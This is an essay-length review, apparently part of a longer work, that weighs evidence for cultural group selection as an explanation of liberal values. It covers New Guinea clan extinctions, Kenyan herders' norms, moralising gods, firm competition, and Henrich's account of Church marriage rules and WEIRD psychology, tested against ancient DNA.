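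Boyd and colleagues get similar results without war if groups die out at random and those with the helpful norm are more likely to settle the vacant land. But competition may be less effective than these simulations suggest if groups compete mainly with their neighbours, because a cooperative group's neighbours are often cooperative too and so are hard to displace. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that this kind of effect makes costly cooperation harder, though not impossible, to evolve.

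Imitation can spread norms much faster than conquest, and without violence. People see that a neighbouring group is doing well and copy it. Once enough of them have switched, following the new norm benefits people in their own group more than following the old one, so the rest switch too. Their group then becomes an example to its other neighbours. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* adds that imitation lets people combine helpful norms that arose in different groups, whereas a conquered people usually has to adopt the conqueror's customs as a whole.

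This cascade depends on who copies whom. In the simulations, the norm spreads when people copy only a few neighbouring groups, because one successful group is then a large part of what they see. If people copy from hundreds of groups at random, they rarely meet anyone from the successful group, so too few of them adopt its norm for the rest of their own group to follow, and the norm stays where it began.

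Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this is group selection, since a copied norm seems to need some individual advantage to spread within its new group. It does, at least where people copy whatever benefits them. But the old norm also benefited each person while most people followed it. Self-interest explains why either norm persists, but people switched because of the comparison between groups.

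People can copy only what they can see. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with fishing crews. Neighbours can see a radio antenna on a boat and get one too, but they may never learn of a good bookkeeping system, which would then spread only if crews without it went out of business. Likewise, a government can copy another country's constitution in a few months but may not notice the habits of trust that make the constitution work.

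Imitators also don't need to know why a practice succeeds. *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of a book by Boyd, describes his view that people adapt to their surroundings largely by imitating blindly rather than by thinking problems through. The economist Friedrich Hayek, whose work Henrich regards as a forerunner of the theory, similarly respected inherited rules that nobody designed. Huemer's reformers, by contrast, win because they reason better. People who imitate blindly may also copy a rich country's religion or style of dress when its wealth came from something else.

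Migration can also spread a norm peacefully, although many migrants are fleeing violence. *Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* applies the Price equation to this case by letting groups with higher average payoffs grow at the expense of the others. But migration makes cooperation more common overall only if the newcomers take it up. In the earlier example, suppose the first group grows from 100 to 150 because 50 typical members of the second group join it, and nobody changes their behaviour. The first group then has 90 cooperators and the second has 10, so half of all the people still cooperate. A successful group can therefore spread its norms as fast as it can absorb newcomers, but if people arrive faster than that, they may change the norms that attracted them.

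### Which values help a group

A norm can spread in any of these ways without being correct. Selection between groups favours whatever helps a group in its setting. Honesty and trust may help a port that lives by trading with strangers, while obedience to a war leader and hostility to outsiders may help more on a frontier where neighbours raid one another's cattle. Darwin's list already included both kinds of trait, since it had obedience as well as sympathy.

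Cooperation within a group may depend on conflict with other groups. In a simulation that Boyd, Richerson and colleagues published in 2003, people could contribute to a common good, contribute and punish those who did not, or do neither. Groups sometimes fought, the more cooperative side was more likely to win, and a copy of the winning group replaced the loser. A plausible amount of fighting kept both cooperation and punishment common, as long as people learned quickly compared with how often they adopted ideas from other groups.

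Luck also affects which values appear to succeed. Boyd and colleagues suggest that defeat in the Second World War turned Japan from a militaristic morality towards a more pacifist one. But the battles of the Coral Sea and Midway might easily have gone the other way. If the United States had then sued for peace, the Japanese might have concluded that militarism works. Once a norm is common, conformity and punishment can preserve it long after it has stopped being useful, so a dominant value may not help the people who hold it today.

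The theory can explain much of the liberal trend. If Johnson and Koyama are right that tolerant cities grew faster after 1600, those cities had more to offer migrants and gave others more reason to copy them. Many governments may have adopted the laws of rich liberal countries because they wanted to be rich too. Henrich has since used competition between groups to help explain how the West became unusually individualistic.

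However, the theory explains equality within a group more easily than the moral equality of all persons. A country benefits when its citizens trust one another and can use their talents, and it may benefit from treating foreigners decently if it wants their trade or labour. It is harder to see what it gains by sparing people it could safely exploit. Respect for fellow citizens may widen in the way Singer describes. Universal concern would then be a side effect of a norm that succeeded for other reasons, and it would probably weaken in groups that it puts at a serious disadvantage, though perhaps only over centuries.

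## How well the evidence supports selection between groups

Examples such as the Nuer and the Dinka illustrate cultural group selection, but a supporter of the theory could choose examples that suit it. A proper test has to show that neighbouring groups hold different norms, that these differences affect which groups do well, and that the norms of successful groups then spread. Most studies address only one of these claims.

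### How much neighbouring groups differ

In *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups* (2020), the anthropologists Carla Handley and Sarah Mathew measured how much norms differ among four groups of herders in northern Kenya, the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana. These groups compete for pasture and water, and sometimes raid one another's cattle. Handley and Mathew asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about matters such as family life, crime and raiding.

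They summarised the answers with a statistic called F_ST, the share of the total variation in a trait that lies between groups. For two samples of equal size, it is

F_ST = (p₁ − p₂)² / 4p̄(1 − p̄)

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group who agree with a statement and p̄ is their average. If 70% of one group and 30% of the other agree, F_ST is 0.16. If the shares are 55% and 45%, it is only 0.01.

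Averaged over the 49 norms, roughly 10 to 20% of the cultural variation lay between competing ethnic groups (pairwise F_ST ranged from 0.087 to 0.215). The share of genetic variation between groups is typically below 1%, according to ASU News' *Is human cooperativity an outcome of competition between cultural groups?* Among 27 neighbouring ethnic groups in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the largest genetic difference was 0.2%.

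*Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) discusses a simple model of altruism that shows why this gap matters. Each altruist loses an amount c and produces a benefit b, which the whole group shares equally. The Price equation then implies that altruism spreads only if b × F_ST is greater than c. With an F_ST of 0.01, b has to be more than 100 times c. With the Kenyan figures, it has to be only about 5 to 11 times c. Norms that people enforce by punishment can spread under even easier conditions. But a high F_ST shows only that selection between groups could work, since groups that never compete can also differ a great deal.

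Handley and Mathew therefore tested a further prediction, that people should be more willing to cooperate with strangers from culturally similar groups. They gave participants 16 short stories in which someone could help or harm a stranger, for example by sharing a well or stealing livestock, and asked whether the person had done the right thing. The stranger came from the same clan, another clan or another ethnic group. When F_ST rose from 0.05 to 0.15, the predicted chance that a participant would favour cooperation fell by nearly half.

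This result is weaker than it looks. The stories measured what people approve of, which may differ from what they do. Handley and Mathew also gave everyone who heard about a stranger from another ethnic group the same value for cultural difference (F_ST), an average over all four groups, except for some Rendille who heard specifically about Samburu. The analysis therefore shows little more than that people favour their own clan over other clans and their own ethnic group over outsiders, which many theories predict. Cultural difference also had a correlation of 0.93 with geographic distance, so their effects are hard to separate. Handley and Mathew reply that differences in raiding norms predicted cooperation best and were less closely tied to distance, with a correlation of 0.63.

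The Rendille were an exception. They approved of cooperating with Samburu more often than with Rendille of another clan, even though the other clan was culturally closer. They are a small and militarily weak people who depend on the Samburu's friendship. Handley and Mathew suggest that Rendille elders may have arrived at these norms through discussion, in which case competition between groups is not needed to explain them.

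### How often groups disappear

In 1995, Joseph Soltis, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the best-known estimate of how fast groups replace one another, using ethnographers' records from New Guinea. Turchin summarises their figures in *The New Guinea Puzzle*. Between 1.6% and 31.3% of clans died out in each 25-year generation, depending on the people, with a median of 16.7%. Among the Mae Enga, where about 35% of men died from war, the figure was 18%. Most of these clans had lost a war and scattered. Soltis and his colleagues concluded that a helpful norm would need about 500 to 1,000 years to spread in this way.

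A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose that clans without the norm die out at the median rate, clans with it never do, and the survivors resettle the empty land in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of clans with the norm to clans without it then grows by 20% per generation, and the norm takes about 600 years to spread from 10% to 90% of clans. At the highest extinction rate it takes about 300 years, and at the lowest about 6,800. Real norms would spread more slowly, because many clans die out for reasons unrelated to the norm.

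Conquest at this pace cannot explain why nearly every country abolished slavery within about two centuries. If selection between groups spread liberal values, it must have worked mainly through imitation and migration, and New Guinea provides little evidence for either.

Peter Turchin, who builds mathematical models of history, also doubts that clan extinctions are good evidence of competition between cultures. Warring clans usually belonged to the same people and spoke the same language. More than a thousand languages survive in New Guinea, so whole cultural groups must rarely have disappeared. The Kenyan data support his point, since F_ST between clans or territorial sections of the same ethnic group was at most 0.058. If New Guinea's clans were as similar to each other as the Kenyan ones, the winners and losers of their wars mostly held the same norms.

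### War and the growth of states

Turchin's theory holds that war drove the growth of large states. Critics cited New Guinea against it, since New Guinea had early farming and constant war but no states. Turchin replies that mountains and forest kept wars there small. On the open Eurasian steppe, by contrast, a few peoples spread their languages over thousands of kilometres.

In *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (2013), Turchin and three colleagues simulated the history of Africa, Asia and Europe from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. States in the simulation could acquire institutions that helped them stay together as they grew. These institutions burdened states and tended to decay, but states that had them won more wars. War became more intense as chariots and cavalry spread from the steppe. The simulation explained 65% of the variation in where and when large states arose,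 whereas a version without the spread of military technology explained only 16%.

In 2020 Thomas Currie, Turchin and others compared where the largest societies were located in Africa, Asia and Europe over 3,000 years. These societies were more common in places with a longer history of farming and in places closer to the steppe. Naturally fertile regions had no clear advantage. However, distance from the steppe is only an indirect measure of the intensity of war, and places near the steppe also differed in trade and access to horses.

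In 2022, Turchin and colleagues published a broader test, *Disentangling the Evolutionary Drivers of Social Complexity*. They used Seshat, a databank of coded information about past societies, to compare 17 possible causes of growing social complexity in more than 100,000 combinations. The best model combined rising agricultural productivity with new military technology, especially iron weapons and cavalry.

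These studies are fairly strong evidence that war helped to produce large states, but weaker evidence of how it did so. Rulers threatened by cavalry may have built armies and tax offices in response, without less organised kingdoms having to disappear first. The 2013 simulation includes selection among institutions, but it was checked against the territory of real states, not against records of their norms. Many of the states that succeeded, such as Rome, were slaveholding empires, so military competition did not reliably favour liberal values.

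### The dispute over moralising gods

Some gods punish people for wronging one another, while others care mainly about sacrifices and taboos. The psychologist Ara Norenzayan and his colleagues argue that belief in the first kind, called moralising gods, helped strangers to trust one another, so societies that held this belief could grow larger and spread their religion. If they are right, moralising gods should generally have appeared before or during a society's growth.

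In 2019 the anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse, together with Turchin and others, reported in *Nature* that moralising gods usually appeared after the steepest rise in social complexity. They used data from the Seshat databank on 414 societies in 30 regions over the past 10,000 years. But for 61% of the entries on moralising gods, the databank had no evidence either way, and the researchers had counted these entries as showing no such belief. Small societies without writing leave few traces of what they believed, so this choice made the gods seem to appear late. Bret Beheim and colleagues, including Henrich and Norenzayan, showed that the conclusion depended on it. In their corrected analysis the gods tended to appear before the rise in complexity, though they warned that the data still had serious problems. Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper in 2021.

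They then repeated the work with more data and new measures of belief in supernatural punishment, and again found that such beliefs had not driven the growth of complex societies. In the new analysis, war and the resources to support it encouraged both complexity and moralising religion, which would explain why the two often occur together.

The answer also depends on which beliefs are considered. In 2015 Joseph Watts and colleagues studied 96 Austronesian cultures, found from Madagascar to Easter Island, and used the family tree of their languages to infer the order in which traits appeared. Belief in supernatural punishment, broadly defined, came before political complexity, but belief in a moralising high god did not. Belief in ancestral spirits who punish theft might have the same effect as belief in an all-seeing god. The order of events alone cannot settle the question, because a religion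 that arrived late could still have helped a large society survive.

### Competition between firms

Firms fail much more often than tribes or states, so researchers can observe competition between them directly. In *The Origins of Human Pro-Sociality* (2018), Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele tested whether people become more trusting when their employers face more competition. They reasoned that a firm whose employees do not cooperate is more likely to fail in a competitive industry. They measured cooperativeness with a standard survey question about whether most people can be trusted. Handley and Mathew called the study the most direct support for cultural group selection before their own.

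Among 614 American workers, trust was higher in industries where the 50 largest firms had a smaller share of sales. Where that share was 10 percentage points smaller, about 2 percentage points more workers said that people can be trusted. This could have many explanations, so Francois and colleagues looked at a change that increased competition for reasons unrelated to trust. From the 1970s onwards, American states lifted restrictions on banks from other states at different times. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust stayed level for about three years and then began to rise. The researchers estimate that the reform raised the share of trusting people by 1.6 percentage points a year. Ten years at that rate would add 16 points, which seems surprisingly large for a banking law.

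*Cultural group selection in the workplace* (Darwinian Business, 2018) reports that the researchers also followed German workers over time and found that those who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting. This fits the theory's assumption that newcomers adopt the norms of the group they join, but it does not show that less trusting firms went out of business.

Finally, in an experiment in France, players had a new partner in each of 19 rounds. Each round, both partners received €10 and decided how much to put into a shared pot. The pot grew by half and the pair split it equally, so a player got back only 75 cents of every euro contributed. The average first contribution was just over €2, and contributions then declined. In a second version, a pair received its pot only if the pot was at least as large as another pair's. Contributions began about twice as high and stayed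 high, and these players afterwards reported more trust in people generally.

The researcher Oliver Scott Curry objected that nearly every theory of cooperation predicts that people will cooperate more when they gain more from it. This objection seems right for the experiment. A player in the second version who contributed nothing risked losing the whole pot, so competition changed what was in each player's own interest. Francois and colleagues note that players gave more after seeing their rivals do well, and interpret this as copying a successful group. But players facing strong rivals also needed a bigger pot to be paid at all. The higher trust afterwards is more interesting because it suggests that people generalise from cooperation that began as self-interest.

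### Other explanations of the same evidence

Groups that have inherited the same norms may still behave differently because their circumstances differ. Richerson and colleagues (2016) make the case for cultural group selection in *Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation*. Replying in the same journal, Pat Barclay and Daniel Krupp discuss the "culture of honour" in the American South, which many scholars regard as an inherited norm of answering insults with violence. They cite research in which income inequality fully accounted for the difference in homicide rates between southern and northern states.

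The Kenyan study meets this objection better than most, because the four peoples live in similar ways on adjoining and sometimes overlapping land. But people's circumstances can also lead them to act against the norms they profess. The Mukogodo, another Kenyan people, say they prefer sons, but the anthropologist Lee Cronk found that parents invest more in daughters, apparently because poor Mukogodo men have trouble competing for wives with men from richer neighbouring peoples. A survey of norms would not have shown this, and a norm that people do not follow can hardly determine whether their group succeeds.

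Individual self-interest may also be enough to explain cooperation. Dorsa Amir, Matthew Jordan and David Rand accept that culture evolves but think cooperation can spread without competition between groups. People learn what usually benefits them and carry the habit into new situations. They may also vote for a rule that forces everyone to contribute to a common project, since each gains if all contribute. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom described an example in the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, where fishermen were exhausting their stocks in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on a system of fishing rights that benefited everyone and made cheats easy to catch. They did not need to copy a more successful village or fear defeat by one.

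Handley and Mathew answer that self-interest cannot easily explain raiding. In one Turkana area, raids cause half of all deaths among adult men. Herders know this, and elders sometimes try to negotiate peace. Yet the prevailing norms encourage raids on other peoples while discouraging raids on nearly a million fellow Turkana. This is a good argument against the view that people simply adopt whatever rules would benefit them most. But self-interest does not always lead to peace, because if no one can punish raiders from the other side, each people may have reason to keep raiding even though all would be better off if everyone stopped.

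There is also evidence against conformity, one of the mechanisms that should keep groups different. In experiments with games like the French one, Maxwell Burton-Chellew and colleagues found that people who could learn from others tended to copy those who earned most. These were often the most selfish players, so copying reduced cooperation. Such games last about an hour and include few of the punishments and concerns about reputation found in village life, but the results suggest that people are less conformist about cooperation than they are in some models.

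Barclay and Krupp's most general complaint is that one can describe almost any success as the success of a group. A fast herd of deer, for example, may survive only because each deer outruns predators for itself. To show that selection acts on groups, researchers have to show that a feature of the group made it succeed and that people passed this feature on culturally. The same difficulty affects *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2025), in which Marín, Clark and colleagues found 280 studies supporting selection at several levels at once, in organisms from viruses to humans. They counted a study as support if it measured selection at more than one level, even when selection between individuals mattered more. They also left out 166 papers that treated group selection as merely possible. The review shows that biologists can measure selection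 between groups, but not how much such selection shaped human norms.

Supporters can also be tempted to define success after the fact. Curry and colleagues surveyed 60 societies and found that people everywhere approved of helping relatives, helping the group, returning favours and being brave. Critics see this as evidence against the idea that punishment can make almost any norm stable. Supporters could reply that groups with worse norms have already died out, but then the theory would seem to be confirmed whether groups differed greatly or not at all. Cristina Acedo-Carmona and Antoni Gomila raise a similar problem. If successful cultures replace their neighbours, regions should become more uniform, yet many peoples in northern Ghana and in Oaxaca in Mexico have kept their separate identities despite long contact. Supporters could reply that these peoples make their living in different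 ways, or that selection needs more time. Such replies may be true, but they protect the theory by making it predict less.

In *Cultural group selection is plausible* (2016), Turchin and Currie agree that the theory's assumptions often hold and that researchers now need to test its predictions against other explanations. Turchin's work on the steppe is a good example of such a test, because its simulation specified where and when large states should have appeared.

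### From cooperation to liberal values

The theory's best-supported claim is that neighbouring peoples differ far more in their norms than in their genes. Researchers also have good evidence that groups defeat and absorb one another, and that competition makes people cooperate more within their own group. They have much less evidence that a particular norm made one group outlast another, or that other groups adopted a norm because they saw it succeed. The theory would need these steps to explain the liberal trend.

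Most of the tests also concern cooperation, which is compatible with very illiberal values. The Turkana norms protect a million people from cattle raids but encourage violence against everyone else nearby. Francois and colleagues measured trust in people generally, which is closer to a liberal outlook, but a trusting person may still oppose votes for women or religious freedom. Testing the theory on liberal values would require comparing similar societies that did and did not adopt a value such as toleration, then checking whether others imitated the successful ones. Johnson and Koyama made this comparison for European cities' toleration of Jews, but whether other cities became tolerant because they saw the tolerant ones grow is still an open question.

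## The rise of WEIRD psychology as a test case

Henrich has since applied the theory to the history of the West. In *The WEIRDest People in the World* (2020), he asks why people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies think differently from most of humanity. On average, they are more individualistic, conform less, trust strangers more and favour their relatives less. These traits are not themselves liberal values, but someone who already applies the same rules to strangers as to cousins is closer to accepting the moral equality of persons.

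### From marriage rules to markets

Henrich's account begins with clans. *The Church, intensive kinship, and global psychological variation* (Schulz, Bahrami-Rad and colleagues, 2019), which Henrich co-wrote, argues that tight-knit kin groups helped communities defend land and organise work after people took up farming about 12,000 years ago. Members of such groups do well by obeying their elders, conforming and putting relatives first. Marriage between cousins strengthens ties within the group, and about one in ten marriages worldwide is still between relatives.

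The Western Church, the branch of Christianity that became Roman Catholicism, undermined these groups by regulating marriage. Passmore and Watts list some of the steps in *WEIRD People and The Western Church*. In 305 a synod at Elvira, in Spain, forbade widowers to marry their late wives' sisters. Pope Gregory I banned marriage between first cousins in a letter of 600, and a ban in 874 covered third cousins. Early in the second millennium the Church extended the ban to sixth cousins. It also opposed polygamy, concubinage, adoption and remarriage, so many family lines died out for lack of a legitimate heir. Couples were supposed to choose each other freely and often had to set up their own household. By 1500, and in some regions centuries earlier, most of Europe lived in small households without strong clans.

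People without a clan still needed protection, credit and business partners. Henrich thinks they increasingly found them in voluntary associations of non-relatives, such as guilds and self-governing towns. In this setting, it helped to have a good reputation among strangers and to treat them fairly. People became more individualistic and more trusting, which made it easier to trade with strangers, and the law came to deal with individuals instead of families. Towns, commerce and eventually industry grew. The later steps also reinforced the earlier ones, because people who can earn a living in a market depend less on their relatives.

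Nobody in this account chose the values for their results. Church leaders wanted to prevent what they regarded as incest, and the anthropologist Jack Goody suspected that they also wanted property that would otherwise have stayed in the family. Neither they nor the couples who obeyed them foresaw individualism or industrial wealth. In Huemer's account, by contrast, reformers notice a moral error and persuade others to correct it. A realist could reply that loyalty to relatives distorts moral judgement, so people judged moral questions better once clans had weakened, whatever the bishops intended. Even so, the insight would have been a by-product of marriage rules.

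### Church exposure and psychology today

Schulz and colleagues tested parts of this account with 24 measures of individualism, conformity and fairness towards strangers. Some come from surveys and laboratory games. In one survey, people said whether they would lie in court to protect a friend whose reckless driving had killed a pedestrian. Other measures, such as the number of parking tickets a country's diplomats at the United Nations left unpaid while they had immunity, show how people behave when little prevents them from being selfish.

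The researchers compared these measures with the number of centuries each population had spent under the medieval Western Church, allowing for migration after 1500. Across countries, Church exposure correlated at 0.63 with a scale combining 17 of the measures. The researchers also built an index of kinship intensity from five customs: cousin marriage, polygamy, extended households, clans, and marriage within the community. Countries with less intensive kinship were more individualistic and trusting. The Eastern Church never adopted the broad bans on cousin marriage and was slow to enforce other rules. Exposure to it had no clear relationship with psychology once the researchers controlled for geography. This is what the theory predicts, although few countries were under the Eastern Church.

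Because countries differ in so many ways, Schulz and colleagues also made two narrower comparisons. They dated the spread of bishoprics through 440 regions of Europe and compared regions within the same country. Longer exposure to bishoprics was associated with more trust and fairness and less conformity. In the regions of Spain, France, Italy and Turkey, the only ones for which they had figures on cousin marriage, more cousin marriage was associated with less trust and fairness and more conformity, but its link with individualism was not statistically significant. In Italian provinces with almost no cousin marriage, over 60% of people used cheques, compared with under 30% where it was most common. The average Italian province donated 28 bags of blood per 1,000 inhabitants, and provinces with twice as much cousin marriage donated about 8 fewer.

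The last comparison was among people born in Europe to immigrant parents, who had grown up in the same countries but whose parents came from places with different histories. An extra thousand years of Church exposure in the mother's country was associated with a difference of 16 to 29% of a standard deviation on four psychological measures. The link between kinship and psychology also held among people whose ancestral countries had spent less than 120 years under the Church's marriage rules. This suggests that family structure itself affects psychology, whether or not the Church changed it.

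Schulz and colleagues warn that history offers no decisive natural experiment, so it is hard to prove that the Church's rules changed families or that families changed psychology. Their evidence for the second link is stronger, because the relationship between families and psychology also holds in places the medieval Church hardly reached.

### Shared ancestry and the power of the Church

Passmore and Watts concentrate on the first link. Canada, Australia and the United States inherited much of their culture from Britain, so they are not three independent cases. If British families had been small for some unrelated reason, all three countries would still seem to support the theory. Passmore and Watts therefore repeated the analysis for 148 nations, using a family tree of languages to allow for shared ancestry. In the simple model, a century under the Western Church lowered kinship intensity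 by 0.23 standard deviations. With the language tree, the estimate fell to 0.06, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.10. Over a thousand years, these estimates imply reductions of 2.3 and 0.6 standard deviations.

They also question the measure of exposure, which counts only years in which a country's rulers had adopted the marriage rules. Rulers may have been more willing to adopt them where kinship was already loose. In that case, kinship would have shaped the policy, or each would have influenced the other.

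In *Cognitive bugs, alternative models, and new data*, Henrich (2022) answers that controlling for language removes part of the effect he wants to measure. The Roman Church reached Kent, and the English later conquered Wales, Scotland and Ireland, spreading both their language and the Church's rules. If the rules helped a people to expand, its language would have spread too. This is a fair objection to treating 0.06 as the true effect. However, it doesn't turn one historical case into several. If conquest and settlement carried small families from England to a dozen countries, those countries show that the English expanded but add little evidence that the Church made English families small.

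Henrich regards the comparison of countries as his weakest evidence. Some of his stronger evidence comes from language. English speakers call a spouse's sister a "sister-in-law" because canon law counted her as a sister. German dialects adopted similar terms, except for Yiddish, which was spoken by Jews. He also cites research in the Democratic Republic of Congo that compared members of the same ethnic group living in the same city. Those whose home villages were near an old Christian mission had weaker kin ties and a different moral psychology. However, missions in Africa also influenced schooling, so marriage rules may not have been the only cause.

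Henrich thinks the comparison of European regions is perhaps the best test. The sociologist Fenggang Yang noticed that the graphs in Henrich's book rely heavily on Turkey. Without it, the line linking cousin marriage to trust would be flat. This weakens the graphs more than the statistical analysis, which compares Turkish regions only with one another.

Historians doubt that the medieval Church had the power this account gives it. Brian Connolly, Hans Hummer and Sara McDougall, writing for the American Historical Association (2020), point out that no single Church could impose such a change in the early Middle Ages. The rules varied, and people routinely ignored them. Kings and nobles kept marrying close relatives, and little evidence survives about anyone else.

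Cousin marriage was also very common in Europe between 1750 and 1850. Charles Darwin married his first cousin in 1839. By some estimates, up to a tenth of marriages between white people in the American South before the Civil War were between first or second cousins. This is awkward for Henrich because industry and the campaign against slavery took off in the same period. He could reply that the Darwins married within their circle but did not live in a clan, and that cousin marriage is only one of the five customs in the index. That seems reasonable, but it means that cousin marriage, which many of the European results rely on, can be a poor measure of clan strength.

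### European families before the rules took hold

Henrich's account also requires that Europeans had intensive kinship before the Church changed it. His evidence for the Roman Empire is tomb inscriptions in which husband and wife have the same family name. Only one of the four kinds of cousin marriage produces such a match, so he subtracts a share for coincidence and multiplies the rest by four. This gives cousin marriage rates of about 29% in northern Italy, 25% in Spain and 72% in Noricum, roughly modern Austria. The last figure is hard to believe, and it shows how much the estimates depend on his assumptions about names.

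Ancient DNA provides a more direct test. People whose parents are closely related inherit long stretches of identical DNA from both. In *Parental relatedness through time revealed by runs of homozygosity in ancient DNA*, Ringbauer, Novembre and Steinrücken (2021) looked for such stretches in 1,785 people from the past 45,000 years. Their criterion would identify about 88% of the children of first cousins, but only 54 people, or 3%, met it. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* reports a similar result, with 29 of 1,396 people. Most of these people lived long before Rome. Republican Rome was an exception, with 3 of 11, but that sample is too small to support Henrich's estimates.

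The same data suggest that cousin marriage became more common outside Europe. Ringbauer and colleagues found signs of closely related parents in 2 of 28 ancient people from the Levant and 30 of 102 living people from the region. In what is now north-western Pakistan, they found such signs in 1 of 99 ancient people and 33 of 98 living people from five groups. Schulz and colleagues themselves mention that Islamic inheritance customs encouraged one form of cousin marriage. The gap between Europe and the Middle East may therefore be due as much to a rise in the Middle East as to a decline in Europe.

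Henrich's claim about descent through men has stronger support. Mittnik and Bentley (2026), in *Multi-disciplinary Approaches to Prehistoric Kinship Systems of Europe*, review cemeteries across the continent. In much of Neolithic and Bronze Age Europe, sons stayed in their community while daughters left to marry, and one French site contains seven generations of men descended from a single ancestor. But customs varied. Cousin marriage was frequent in the Bronze Age Aegean, perhaps because it kept olive groves in the family, and in part of Iron Age Britain men rather than women moved when they married.

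The most relevant new evidence dates from when the Church was only beginning its campaign. Blöcher, Vallini and colleagues, in *Demography and life histories across the Roman frontier in Germany 400–700 ce* (2026), sequenced 258 ancient genomes, most of them from village cemeteries in southern Germany, and reconstructed family trees at two sites, Altheim and Büttelborn. They identified 68 couples who apparently had children only with each other. Only five people had children with more than one partner, and each could have had those partners one after the other. No man appears to have married his brother's widow, a common way of keeping an alliance between families.

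The villagers also avoided marrying relatives. Spouses were never closer than sixth-degree relatives, which rules out first and second cousins, even though each village had at most about 70 people per generation. The graves suggest small households. At Büttelborn, a father, mother and three children were buried together, apart from an aunt and more distant cousins. Men still had some priority, since family lines continued through sons in 29 cases and daughters in 11, and most women moved to their husband's village.

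The family pattern therefore probably appeared before the Church could enforce it in the region, but not before Christianity arrived there. The Church issued its marriage rules more often from the seventh century, and the Bavarian law code that forbade incest dates from the eighth. Yet some graves contain Christian symbols from the late fifth century, and church councils were already condemning marriage between close relatives around 500. Nature Asia's summary of the study attributes the monogamous nuclear family to the rise of Christianity. Joachim Burger, who led the research, told Scientific American that the pattern developed in late Roman society, which wrote it into law. Blöcher and colleagues think that Romans in the West tended to avoid marrying close relatives before they became Christian, and that the Church reinforced the habit.

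If they are right, the Church played a smaller part than Henrich believes. In his theory, bishops gradually weakened clans over many centuries, but these villagers had small, monogamous families near the beginning of that period. He could still argue that the Church preserved the pattern and carried it to places Rome had never ruled. In the regional comparison by Schulz and colleagues, the link between Church exposure and cousin marriage remained after they controlled for Roman influence. The German villages also may not have been typical. *Five centuries of consanguinity, isolation, health, and conflict in Las Gobas* describes a medieval cemetery in northern Spain where at least four people had closely related parents.

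### Whether the psychology made Europe rich

The link between psychology and wealth matters most for group success, but it has the least direct evidence. Schulz and colleagues did not test it; they mention only that other researchers have used such psychological differences to explain innovation and prosperity.

Henrich's main argument is that wealth and markets cannot have started the process, because Europe was less developed than China and the Islamic world when its kinship ties loosened. The German genomes strengthen this argument by placing small families even earlier, in a poor society that had just lost its Roman government. But if villagers in the sixth century already had small families, well over a thousand years passed before industry made their descendants rich, so small families cannot have been enough on their own.

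It is also uncertain when the psychology appeared, because all 24 measures describe people of recent times. Small families may have come first, towns and trade may have grown later for other reasons, and individualism may have followed only then. Passmore and Watts cite research, including a study of rural Poland, in which people rely less on relatives as they become more involved in markets. Henrich accepts this for the modern world but denies that it explains how the process began.

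The evidence from immigrants' children counts against the simplest version of this alternative, in which psychology merely follows wealth. Their psychology differed even when Schulz and colleagues compared people living in the same country and controlled for income and education. One analysis also limited the comparison to families from the same country of origin but different ethnic groups, so differences in national wealth could not explain the result. Families evidently pass on some of this outlook whatever their income. But the effects are modest, so present surroundings may matter too.

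East Asia shows that a society can become rich by another route. Yang points out that China, Japan and Korea resemble Western countries in patience, one of the traits Henrich emphasises, although the medieval Church never influenced them. Chinese emigrants in South-East Asia built successful businesses on extended family networks, and some families placed members in different countries as insurance against war and financial crises. Perhaps individualism and trust in strangers helped people to invent modern institutions, while latecomers could copy the institutions first and loosen their family ties afterwards. Henrich mentions that China's government also copied the Western family pattern itself, by promoting "modern", Western-style marriage.

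Conquest and settlement explain much of the rest. Schulz and colleagues describe North Americans and Australians of European origin as cultural descendants of Western Europe, so in those countries the psychology spread mainly because settlers brought it and displaced the people already living there. Connolly and his fellow historians think colonialism explains why maps of kinship show no difference between the old Frankish heartland and most of the Americas. These cases fit cultural group selection, but they do not show that psychology gave the settlers their advantage, because the settlers also had guns, ships and diseases to which the native population had no resistance.

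The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes objects that Henrich's book says very little about slavery and colonialism, though both contributed to Western wealth. Henrich illustrates that wealth partly with average income in the United States since 1800. The average for 1850 included both white landowners and the people they enslaved, with the value of the enslaved people's work counted as the landowners' income. Fuentes also asks whether WEIRD psychology might have helped produce colonialism and slavery. If so, the traits that made these societies successful also promoted practices that liberal values condemn.

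Henrich argues, in a note that Fuentes quotes, that slavery troubled the analytical thinkers among America's founders because it contradicted their declaration that all men are created equal. They could resolve the contradiction by freeing the slaves or by deciding that slaves were a different kind of being. Singer's argument about consistency leaves people with the same two options, and many Americans chose the second. Weak clans and trust in strangers may have made people want general rules, but something else had to persuade them that the rules covered everyone.

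## The case that wealth and safety make people more liberal

Greater comfort and safety may have made people easier to persuade of liberal values. Several social scientists think that people who grow up poor and in danger put order and obedience first, and that people who grow up secure want more freedom and are more willing to grant it to others. If so, a country can become liberal within a few generations without conquering or copying other countries. Cultural group selection requires some groups to do better than their rivals, but rising prosperity could make every country in a region more liberal at once.

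### What people want once they feel secure

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart developed the best-known version of this view. His *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self-Expression Values* (2007) starts from two hypotheses. According to the scarcity hypothesis, nearly everyone wants both material security and freedom, but people give priority to whatever they need most urgently. According to the socialisation hypothesis, people's basic values reflect the conditions of their youth and change little afterwards. A society's values therefore change mainly as younger generations replace older ones, and prosperity begins to affect politics only ten or fifteen years after it arrives, when the first people who grew up in it start to vote.

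Inglehart thinks liberal values depend on whether people can take survival for granted, which in turn depends on the welfare state as well as on income. He would not expect many Kuwaitis to hold these values, because income in Kuwait is unequal and the government is not very effective, and as a result many people there grew up without that security.

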